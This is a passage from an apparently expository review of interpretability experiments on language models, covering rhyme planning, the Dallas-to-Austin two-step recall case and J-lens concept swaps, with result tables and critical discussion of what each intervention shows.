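| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22%, addict 3% |
| "Rabbit" at −10× | habit 95%, rabbit 2%, "crab, it" 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, regret 2%, rabbit 2% |
| "Rabbit" and "habit" at −10× | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3%, savage 3% | it 30%; gift, bit, hit, lift and swift 1% each |
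| Both suppressed, "green" injected | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| "It" rhyme at −10× | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5%, dragon 3% | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3%, lab 2%, ah 2% |
| "It" rhyme at −10×, "ee" rhyme at +10× | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3%, happy 3%, free 3%, bee 2% |

These interventions are strong: setting a feature to −10× subtracts its normal contribution eleven times, compared with three times in the preeclampsia experiment. The "green" feature comes from a different poem, so the researchers set its strength as a multiple of a maximum activation. For the fixed opening, they set "green" to +15× and the other two words to −15×. For whole lines, they used +5× and −10×.

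After "like a starving", suppressing "rabbit" made "habit" by far the most likely next word. When both words were suppressed, the most likely completion had a probability of only 7%. Without the rhyme features, the model named other animals that could be starving. When the "ee" rhyme was added, it mostly named animals that rhyme with "ee". The rhyme and the meaning therefore contributed separately to the choice of word.

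The "green" results fit planning particularly well. After "like a starving", the three most likely completions all ended in "green", but their combined probability was only 41%, and two of them added a noun to make the phrase work. When the model could write the whole line, it ended with "green" in 73% of samples, even with a lower dose of the injected feature. If the feature had only made the model more likely to say "green" at the end, letting it choose the earlier words should not have helped so much.

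### The position of the intervention and the earlier words

As a control, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each token position in turn. The model produced "green" only when they did this at the line break. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that adding "green" anywhere in the text makes the word more likely later.

The researchers also tested whether the candidate rhymes affect words before the last one. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features at the line break activate features for comparisons, such as phrases that begin "like a". They let the model continue from "His hunger was" with "rabbit" suppressed at −10×, and the ending changed from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit", which is no longer a comparison.

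In a larger test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which does not rhyme with "light". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so either the researchers counted some lines that did not end in the injected word or they listed that example by mistake. Like a swap, injection does not show that the model was already considering the new word.

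Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some of these features, or that the model does not always plan.

### Strong evidence for a fallback, weak evidence for weighing

This case supports the representation and fallback claims much better than the preeclampsia case. The graph showed "habit" as the runner-up, and it already had a probability of 19% after "like a starving", so the intervention did not promote an unlikely word. The researchers also ran the second ablation that the fallback claim requires. When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit", "habit" disappeared from the leading completions. The change from "like a" to "a powerful" also shows that the candidates influence how the model gets to its ending, which a single changed answer could not show.

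The evidence that the model compared the two words is much weaker. With "rabbit" suppressed, the "habit" features stayed at 98% of their normal activity, the same percentage as the biliary features. In the test that began at "His hunger was", they appear from the figure to have risen by 6% at most. Again, there is no clear sign that "rabbit" was inhibiting "habit", although the patching method may have hidden this effect.

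The jump in "habit" from 19% to 95% doesn't require a comparison either. "Rabbit" and "habit" had nearly all the probability before the intervention, so removing "rabbit" and renormalising would have brought "habit" close to 100%. The log-odds of "rabbit" over "habit" fell from about 1.5 to −3.9, but we can't tell which word's score changed without a third answer's probability from before the intervention, which isn't available for this test.

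The whole lines do provide a third answer, because many of them end in "it". Suppressing "rabbit" cut its share from 22% to 2%. If the other endings had split those 20 points in proportion to their original shares, "habit" and "it" would each have risen from 34% to about 43%. "It" rose to 44%, but "habit" fell to 26%, so the odds of "habit" against "it" fell from 1 to 1 to about 0.6 to 1. If "rabbit" and "habit" competed, those odds should have risen. With 500 samples, the fall is probably not due to chance.

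There are several possible reasons for this. The two words share most of their letters and sounds, so strongly suppressing one could also suppress the other. Some lines that end in "habit" also mention the animal, such as "A rabbit's most desired habit", and suppressing the idea of a rabbit would make those lines less likely. The candidates may also support each other. Lindsey and colleagues describe the candidate features, in the plural, as activating features for saying "rabbit", so the "habit" feature may have made "rabbit" more likely.

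"Rabbit" wins when the model takes the most likely token at every step, but it comes third when whole lines are sampled. This also complicates the idea that "rabbit" was the favourite and "habit" the fallback. The model may have had several usable endings available, and the words it happened to write first may have helped determine which one it used.

Suppressing both words did more than remove two options. If the remaining endings had kept their proportions, "it" would have risen to about 77%. Instead, "it" fell to 30%, and much of the rest was scattered over rare words. Some of this may be general disruption, which can't be ruled out because this experiment, too, did not test weaker suppression or include a control with unrelated features.

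Researchers could test for weighing by changing the evidence instead. A title about addiction, placed above the same first line, would support "habit" while leaving the carrot and the rhyme in place. If the "rabbit" features at the line break then became less active, this would suggest that support for one word counts against the other.

### "Fight" and "light"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeats part of the experiment with the J-lens, which finds the direction for a word without a transcoder or an attribution graph. The first line is "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the J-lens shows "fight", and the model writes "Prepared to face the coming fight."

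When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model's next word after "Prepared to face the" changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light". As with "rabbit", the planned ending influenced an earlier word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds this by a different method, so the effect is less likely to be an accident of how the transcoder divides up the model's activity.

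The repeat experiment did not test for a fallback rhyme. "Light" rhymes with "night" and might well have been the model's second choice, but a swap can't show that. Suppressing "fight" alone and seeing which word replaced it would have been closer to the original experiment. The swap was also made at every token position, so the result doesn't show whether the line break is special, and only one couplet was tested.

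### Rhyme planning in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot repeat the original experiment on it. Several groups have looked for the same mechanism in open-weight models, with mixed results.

The most direct comparison is *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), which gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The model produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." To count as evidence of planning, a feature had to point towards a later word, and suppressing it had to both remove that word and change the words leading up to it. The researchers found no such feature. The features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word, when cues from sound and from phrases such as "had to grab" combined. The same model did meet the criteria for planning on some programming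 tasks, so the method can give a positive result.

Larger models often encode the rhyme at the line break without using it there. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyming word from a model's activity, and they worked well at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. The paper then used activation patching, replacing the activity at that position with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of lines switched to the other rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did.

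In those two models, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line throughout the layers. Attention can copy information about that word to the line break even if no later computation uses the copy. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme also depended on the last word at first, but from around layer 30 it depended on the line break instead. Patching only five attention heads there produced a 46% switch rate, about three-quarters of the full effect.

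Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, conclude more optimistically that planning is universal and begins in models with about a billion parameters. They steered 23 open models from one rhyme to another, for example from words that rhyme with "sick" to words that rhyme with "pain". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all of them, and in most it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which agrees well with Ma and Rui's results.

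Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a plan. Changing the model's representation of "sick" to resemble "pain" is a lot like changing the word in the prompt, so a model that improvised, looking back at the first line only when it needed a rhyme, would also produce the new rhyme. A second test by Maar and colleagues gives better evidence of planning. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in that word. It still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have been leading towards it. Lines written under steering led towards the new rhyme about as reliably.

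In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ran a similar test on five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the results were mostly negative. They suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line at −3× and added those of another rhyme at 7×. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas the largest model normally rhymes about 60% of the time.

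The steering also changed the middle of the line, but not in a way that clearly prepared for the new ending. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered lines, then had the model complete both with the steering still on. It produced the new rhyme about equally often whichever line it was given. Maar and colleagues instead removed the first line, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

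Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning over a shorter distance. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must write "an" if the word after it will be "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and suppressing features like these made the model less likely to choose "an" when it was correct. Planning one word ahead may be easier to learn than planning a whole line.

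*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the most extensive negative result, from four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin injected features for a new rhyme word at the line break and had the models write the next line, 8,640 times in total. In Gemma 2 2B, the injection was strong enough to make the new word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but it hardly changed the rhyme at the end. One such line was "Around the beach he soon found out." By contrast, when Lindsey and colleagues injected "green" into Claude 3.5 Haiku, the word usually appeared at the end of the line, where a planned rhyme would go.

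Jacopin chose features that promote particular words in the output, so he might have missed a plan stored in another form. He therefore replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activity at the line break, at every layer, with activity from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The test could have detected a switch rate of 1.4%, so the line break has little or no influence on the rhyme in this model.

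Size may explain why the smallest models fail, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3.1-70B shows almost no effect at the line break and the smaller Gemma2 9B shows a clear one. Training data, architecture or tokenization could also matter.

A rhyme family is also a much broader target than a particular word when testing whether a model considers alternatives. A model that has settled on the sound "-ight" may not have chosen between "night" and "light". Maar and colleagues tried to steer between those two words after the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". They could change the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than when they steered between rhyme families. The carrot couplet is still the only example in which suppressing one planned word at the line break led to a second, already active word taking its place.

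## Replacing the middle step of a question: Texas and California

In the medical and rhyme experiments, Lindsey and colleagues mostly weakened one candidate and observed what took its place. In another experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they chose the replacement themselves. The prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin" with 98% probability. The answer depends on a state that the prompt doesn't name, so the model could take two steps, working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. It could also have memorised "Austin" as the likely ending of such a sentence.

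### Two routes to "Austin"

The researchers sorted the most important features into six groups. Three of them, "capital", "state" and "Dallas", represent ideas in the prompt. The "Texas" group contains features for various things connected with the state but not specifically with Dallas or Austin. The other two groups affect the output. The "say a capital" group makes the names of capitals more likely in general, and the "say Austin" group makes the word "Austin" more likely.

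In the attribution graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some help from the state features, and the capital features activate "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" together make "Austin" more likely, both directly and through the "say Austin" group. The graph also has an arrow straight from Dallas to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does take two steps, and that a shortcut operates alongside them.

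### Inhibiting each group

To test the graph, the researchers set the activations of five of the groups to −2 times their normal values, one group at a time. I matched some of the results in the table to their groups by elimination, using the paper's description of the effects.

| Group inhibited | Most likely next words |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 98% |
| Dallas | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33%, Springfield 3% |
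| Texas | nothing above 11%; located 8%, not 7%, Austin 6% |
| State | Austin 91%, the 1%, Texas 1% |
| Capital | Texas 66%, the 6%, larger 3% |
| Say a capital | Texas 76%, located 4%, Houston 3%, Austin 1% |

Most of these results fit the graph. Inhibiting the Dallas features reduced the Texas and "say Austin" features to zero and left the other groups at 88% or more of their normal level. Inhibiting the "capital" features reduced both output groups to 5% or less, and the model then named the state, as if it had stopped after the first step.

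Texas is the intermediate concept here, so suppressing it corresponds to suppressing preeclampsia or "rabbit". Unlike in those cases, no alternative replaced it. The "say a capital" features stayed at their normal level, but the model had no clear answer. That makes sense if the model hadn't represented any other state as a candidate, and nothing in the prompt would lead it to do so.

Inhibiting Dallas produced two strong answers, Albany and Sacramento, but these are the capitals of New York and California, two states unrelated to the prompt. They are probably the model's defaults when it has to name a state capital without knowing the state. A researcher who knew less about American geography could easily mistake Albany for the model's second choice. "Decreased appetite" could also be a default, although the model's rationale connected it to a particular disease.

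### Putting other places where Texas was

To find features for another state, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas. The graph had the same shape, with California in place of Texas. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features at −2× and activated the California features at +2×, and the model answered "Sacramento". They did the same with features from four other prompts.

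| Inserted place | City in the source prompt | Dose | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | +2× | Sacramento 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | +2× | Atlanta 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | +8× | Victoria 92% |
| China | Shanghai | +8× | Beijing 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | +8× | Constantinople 93% |

Each answer is the right capital for the inserted place. "Sacramento" is the weakest evidence of the five, because the model also tends to give it when it has no state to use. "Constantinople" is hard to explain as a default answer or as a result of damage.

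Lindsey and colleagues had to inject the features for places that aren't US states four times as strongly as those for states. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt, which asks about a state. The later layers evidently don't require the place to be a state, since they still find its capital. But at +8×, the researchers may be forcing a computation that the model wouldn't carry out on any ordinary prompt.

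### What a replacement can show

Lindsey and colleagues inserted California rather than Sacramento, and the model supplied the capital itself. This is strong evidence that later layers take a place from the middle step and find its capital. Replacing a concept gives better evidence than removing it, because general damage could easily make "Austin" less likely but would not produce the matching capital five times.

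As with any swap, though, the researchers supplied the alternative, so the result isn't evidence that the model had considered California. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, checked this more directly in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google. They applied the J-lens to the model's activity at the city's name in 25 US questions that it answered correctly. From an early layer, the lens's top five words usually included the right state, but they never included a wrong state taken from another question, such as California for Dallas. Even so, when they replaced Texas with California at that position, the answer changed from "Austin" (92%) to "Sacramento" (89%).

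One result of the swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles competition between places. Inhibiting Texas alone left the "say Austin" features at 21% of normal, but in four of the five swaps they seem to have fallen to zero, as if the inserted place suppressed those features. In the fifth, the Byzantine swap, they stayed at 18%. Even if the effect is real, the researchers inserted the competing place, so the result doesn't show that the model compares places when nobody intervenes.

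### When a removal only partly works

The shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" makes interventions on Texas harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of "Austin" over its closest rival are 5. The Texas route contributes 4, the shortcut contributes 2, and everything else subtracts 1. Counting only those two answers, "Austin" has a probability of about 99%.

Setting the Texas features to zero leaves log-odds of 1, so "Austin" still has a 73% probability. The Texas route supplied most of the original log-odds, so a researcher who concluded from this result that the model doesn't use Texas would be wrong. At −2×, the Texas route contributes −8, the log-odds fall to −7, and the probability of "Austin" drops to nearly zero. The shortcut still contributes 1, but a researcher who saw only this result might conclude that there is no shortcut. The model may therefore use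 the middle step even when removing it doesn't change the answer, and it may also have another route even when a negative dose does change the answer.

When the researchers inhibited the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, 21% of the "say Austin" activity remained. This remainder may have come from the shortcut, since inhibiting Dallas removed the activity completely. It could also have come from Texas features that the researchers had not included in their group.

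*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a removal that only partly worked. Its software automatically groups a model's individual neurons and labels the groups. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. Either a shortcut or Texas neurons that the software had sorted into other groups could explain why the probability didn't fall further.

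The runner-up was "Oklahoma", at 22.1%. If this is the first word of "Oklahoma City", it refers to the capital of a neighbouring state, which makes it a much more plausible second candidate than Albany. But suppressing Texas didn't necessarily strengthen it. The combined probability of all answers other than "Austin" rose from 3.5% to 47.3%, so if "Oklahoma" had started at about 1.6%, renormalisation alone would have brought it to 22.1%.

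### The same prompt in other open models

Other replications of the Dallas case have mostly matched the original. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), whose paper *circuit-tracer* shares two authors with the original study, found Texas features in Gemma-2 2B and replaced them with California features. They used stronger interventions, −4× for Texas and +10× for California, in layers 16 to 21. For the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model's most likely answer changed from "Austin" (44.1%) to "Sacramento" (30.3%).

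The swap weakened the old answer and strengthened the new one relative to a third answer, "not", which had a probability of 7.7% both before and after. "Austin" fell from 5.7 times as likely as "not" to about 1.1 times as likely. "Sacramento" was not among the top five answers before the swap, so it was less than half as likely as "not", and it rose to 3.9 times as likely. "San" also reached 11.2%, presumably as the start of San Francisco or another Californian city, so the inserted features promoted more than the capital.

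An online demonstration by Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, gave similar results. Suppressing "capital" produced "Texas", and adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". Suppressing Texas produced "Albany", apparently a default answer, which Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited Dallas.

These repetitions all used transcoder features, so they could share any distortion that transcoders introduce. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided this by working with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From 257 neurons important for the Dallas question, they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups. Changing the strength of each group in turn changed the top answer for every group except "state", which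 was also the only group that Lindsey and colleagues could inhibit without displacing "Austin". With Texas suppressed, Llama named the capitals of other states, as the model in Lin's demonstration did, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had no clear answer.

Zahedi and colleagues add that the position of a swap matters. In Gemma-3-4B-it, "Texas" was readable at the word "Dallas" from layer 6 of 34, and at the final word, "is", from layer 23. Swapping in "California" at "Dallas" made the model answer "Sacramento", but the same swap at "is" made it answer "California", so the model apparently uses the state represented at "Dallas" to find the capital. An experimenter who tried only the final word would have wrongly concluded that the capital doesn't depend on the state.

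Their readings also show how easily a lens can suggest alternatives that the model never considered. At "is", the top word in several layers was "Illinois", before "Texas" appeared. The lens was probably picking up the general idea of a US state rather than a wrong first guess, because it also showed "Arizona", "Florida" and "Maryland" at "containing". The model could not have been guessing where Dallas is at that point, since "Dallas" comes later in the prompt.

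An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it does not explain how the model connects "state" with "Dallas". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced the attention heads of Gemma-2 2B on the same prompt. The model moved information about "state" to "containing", and from there linked it to "Dallas".

A joint review by several laboratories, published by Neuronpedia, reports that repeat experiments have reproduced many of the original attribution graph findings. It adds that such a graph can show how a model reached "Austin" on this prompt but does not directly show how the model stores facts in general.

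### Earlier work on unspoken two-step reasoning

Researchers studied such questions before the Dallas experiment. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) found evidence of internal two-step reasoning, but much more for some kinds of question than for others. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) copied activity from later layers back into earlier ones, which helped models answer questions they had got wrong. They proposed that a model sometimes retrieves the middle fact too late to use it for the second step.

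More recent results suggest that models can learn to combine two facts this way, but do not always do so. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trained model in which the middle fact is clearly readable by layer 5, where the second step begins. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), by contrast, most models performed close to chance on a simple two-step question about birth years, although they answered the one-step version almost perfectly. Only models from the largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, began to do better. The Dallas question may be unusually easy because so many texts mention Dallas together with Texas.

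### Answers that appear before the middle step

If a model takes the steps in order, the middle fact should become readable in earlier layers than the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B and questions of two to four steps. Their main analysis covered the questions that the model answered correctly both as a whole and step by step. There were 408 of these for GPT-J and 1,214 for Llama.

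The researchers read the models' activity with Patchscopes, which copies the activity at one position into a placeholder in another prompt. That prompt lists names with descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and the model continues it by describing whatever the copied activity represents. For each middle fact and each answer, they recorded the earliest layer whose copied activity led the model to describe it.

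On four-step questions in Llama, the answer became readable at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average. This was earlier than the first middle fact, which became readable at the question's subject (the equivalent of "Dallas") at layer 5.6 on average. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. GPT-J did not show it on four-step questions, where the answer became readable at layer 9.5 on average and the first middle fact at layer 5.4.

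On average, two-step questions show no inversion, as the paper states. But in the paper's count of individual Llama questions where both items were readable, the answer came first in 37.2% of two-step questions, 46.0% of three-step questions and 69.8% of four-step questions. So even a question as short as the Dallas one could show either order.

Liu and colleagues explain this by treating the answer as a mixture of several routes. Applied to the Dallas question, their formula is roughly

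P(Austin) ≈ P(steps) × P(Texas | Dallas) × P(Austin | Texas) + P(direct) × P(Austin | direct) + other routes

The first term is step-by-step recall. The second is direct recall, in which the wording of the whole question produces the answer without the middle fact, much like the shortcut in the attribution graph. A layer-by-layer reading then shows whichever route is stronger. The formula adds probabilities, but an attribution graph adds contributions to logits, so the two can give different predictions for a removal. If each route led to "Austin" with certainty and the step-by-step route had a weight of 60%, removing that route would leave "Austin" at 40%. When logits are added instead, the probability of "Austin" after the removal depends on how its remaining support compares with the support for other answers.

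To test whether early recall affects the answer, the researchers added random noise to the representation of the subject, ran the question and saved the resulting activity. They then ran the question without noise, but replaced the activity at one layer and position with the saved version. The drop in the probability of the correct answer measures how much the original activity mattered. Earlier studies usually did the reverse, restoring normal activity in a noisy run. Liu and colleagues argue that their method better preserves the balance between the routes.

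In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activity at the last few words had more effect than replacing it at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama, the stronger model, the last words mattered much less than the subject. Liu and colleagues conclude that early recall works like intuition, biasing the final choice, especially in weaker models and on longer questions.

This conclusion is stronger than the intervention supports. Replacing the activity at a position removes everything that position had received from the subject, not only an early version of the answer. Swapping only the early answer for another would be a more direct test. Patchscopes can also produce common names by chance when it reads early layers. The inversion in Llama's four-step questions remained after the researchers filtered out descriptions unrelated to the question, but they did not report how often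 equally plausible wrong answers appeared.

The order in which concepts become readable can also be a poor guide to which ones the model uses. On questions about cities outside the US, Zahedi and colleagues found that the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases, as if the model had memorised the answer. But swapping the country still redirected the answer in 98% of pairs. The model may have both a memorised shortcut and a route through the country, with the inserted country overriding the shortcut because these swaps added four times as much of the new country as they removed of the old one. Removing the country without inserting another would better test how well the shortcut works by itself.

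## Swapping concepts across many prompts: the Jacobian lens experiments

For each new place in the Texas swaps, Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph, grouped its features by hand and looked for a dose that worked. The J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, is quicker because researchers compute it once for a model and can then use it on any prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses it to test swaps in hundreds of trials.

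### A direction for every word

A slight increase in one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that position and at every later position t′. The Jacobian matrix ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) lists these effects, with a row for each number in the final stream and a column for each number at layer ℓ. It is exact only for very small changes.

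A Jacobian computed on a single prompt mixes what a concept generally makes the model say with what that particular prompt does with the concept. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, activity that represents "spider" makes "8" more likely, but in most other texts it doesn't. To isolate the general part, the researchers averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, and over all pairs of positions in which t′ is the same as t or later:

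J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Multiplying this average by the unembedding matrix W converts effects on the final stream into effects on logits. Each row of W J(ℓ) is the direction, or lens vector, for one vocabulary token at layer ℓ.

For example, with invented numbers, suppose some activity raises the logit of "spider" by 1 and that of "8" by 3 in a riddle about legs. It raises "spider" by 2 in a horror story and by 3 in a list of animals, without affecting "8" in either. The average effect is 2 on "spider" and 1 on "8", so the lens reads the activity as "spider". Averaged over a thousand passages on all kinds of topics, the effect on "8" would be much smaller, though not necessarily zero.

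To read the activity h at some position, the researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J(ℓ) h))

where norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies before the unembedding. They then read off the words with the highest scores.

The logit lens, an older method, leaves out J(ℓ) and applies the unembedding directly to the intermediate layers. It works well in late layers but is less reliable in earlier ones. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it often shows the answer instead of the step leading to it. On a question whose unstated middle step was "Mars", the tuned lens showed the answer, "red", from 38% of the model's depth onwards, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

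The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most of their experiments. In the first third of the model's layers, the J-lens mostly shows noise. From about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, it often shows concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it mostly shows the next token.

### From one spider to fifty prompts

The swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts in the residual stream. Dot products would give the wrong amounts, because the lens vectors of related words can overlap. Suppose that the vectors for "spider" and "ant" both have length 1 and a dot product of 0.5, and that the activity consists of 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant". Its dot products with the two vectors are then 5.5 and 3.5, which greatly overstates how much "ant" it contains. The pseudoinverse V† corrects for the overlap and recovers the coordinates c = (5, 1). The full operation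 also has a strength, α:

h ← h + αV(σ(c) − c)

At α = 1, this is the plain exchange described earlier. At α = 2, the activity ends up with −3 units of "spider" and 9 of "ant", which is a strong push away from one concept and towards the other rather than an exchange. If the activity started with equal amounts of both, the operation would do nothing at any strength.

In the spider experiment, where the answer changed from 8 to 6, the researchers first checked that the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, then made the swap at every token position. A similar swap worked across languages. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the lens also showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these English words for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

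The systematic version used 50 two-step questions. For each, the researchers picked a random replacement from the same category as the true middle step, and counted the swap as a success only if the model's top answer became the one that fits the replacement. The swap succeeded on 54% of the questions in Claude Haiku 4.5, and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using directions from the logit lens or the tuned lens succeeded less often in all three models.

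General damage could hardly explain these results, just as it could hardly explain the matching capitals in the Dallas case. Because the results cover many prompts, they are much better evidence that later layers use the middle step than a single prompt would be.

### Whether the replacement brings its own answer

A swap could also succeed if the lens vector for "ant" overlapped with the one for "6". The swap would then insert some of the answer along with the animal, and later layers wouldn't need to compute how many legs an ant has.

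To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly, exchanging 8 for 6, and compared the two kinds of swap at different depths. If swapping the animal worked only by bringing in the answer, both swaps should take effect in the same layers. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent.

This counts against the simpler explanation but doesn't rule it out. In layers where the model has not yet computed the answer, the activity may contain almost no "8" or "6", so exchanging them changes almost nothing. But any "6" hidden in the vector for "ant" would be added in proportion to the amount of "spider" already there. A stricter test would add that amount of "6" by itself in the early layers and see whether the answer changed.

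Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, considers a related explanation. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "is a capital city". A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then answer by combining a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital, without first identifying the country.

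Nanda thinks the timing result makes his alternative explanation unlikely, because a general idea of Frenchness should make the two swaps about equally effective at the same depth. He reproduced the paper's core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But on some of the prompts he examined there, swapping the answer and swapping the middle step were about equally effective, so his alternative explanation remains possible for those prompts.

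An arithmetic example gives stronger evidence that the model computes with the inserted concept. Sonnet 4.5 completed "(4+17)*2+7=" with 49, and the lens showed the intermediate results 21 and 42. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The inserted number was the same both times but the answers differed, so the number alone can't have determined the answer. The lens also showed "doubled", and replacing that with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, or 21 × 3 + 7.

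In Opus 4.5, the researchers found the order of the steps without using lens vectors. They took the average difference in activity between prompts with different intermediate results and added it at one layer at a time. Changing the 21 altered the answer at around 71% of the model's depth, and changing the 42 did so at around 79%. The J-lens shows those numbers most clearly at the same depths.

### The part of a concept that the lens captures

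At any layer, a combination of about 25 J-lens vectors, roughly as many as are active at once, explains less than 10% of the variance in the model's activity. A critic could reasonably say that the concept itself must be mostly represented outside these vectors.

To find out how much the part of a representation that the lens doesn't capture matters, the researchers built a second representation of each middle step without using the lens. For "China", for example, they averaged the model's activity over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the other concepts. They divided the result into a part that lens vectors could reproduce, usually 10% to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. They then swapped each part separately on 90 two-step questions.

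They ran a similar test on the task in which the model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and names it. The lens directions accounted for even less of the variance here, about 6% to 7%.

| What the researchers swapped | Two-step questions: new answer comes first | Naming an item: new item in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 60% | 88% |
| Part of the concept inside the lens directions | 61% | 59% |
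| Part outside them | 28% | 5% |
| Part outside them, with lens coordinates clamped | 6% | no effect |

In the last row, clamping means holding the concept's lens coordinates at their values from the unaltered run. This prevents later layers from translating the changed remainder back into the lens directions. Clamping reduces the success rate on two-step questions from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect seems to depend on that translation.

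But the clamp also keeps the original concept in place. If the lens directions still represent "China" at every layer while the rest of the activity represents "France", the two conflict, and the model may answer based on "China" even if the rest could have determined the answer alone. The 61% and 28% figures are less affected by this problem, and they already show that the smaller part has the larger effect.

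### One swap for many questions

The Dallas experiment always asked for a capital, so it couldn't show whether the model uses the same internal "Texas" for other purposes. The J-lens experiments tested this with a country named in the prompt. In prompts about France, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, in the same way each time. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the model then gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan.

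The larger test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. Each category had four items, so there were 12 ways to replace one with another, for a total of 192 trials. The answer that fits the replacement ranked first in 76 trials (40%) at normal strength and 101 (53%) at double strength.

Success rates varied widely by category. At normal strength, swaps of countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and swaps of number words in none of 48. Swaps of months sometimes succeeded, and swaps of animals rarely did. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, and the new answer often appeared lower in its ranked list of candidates.

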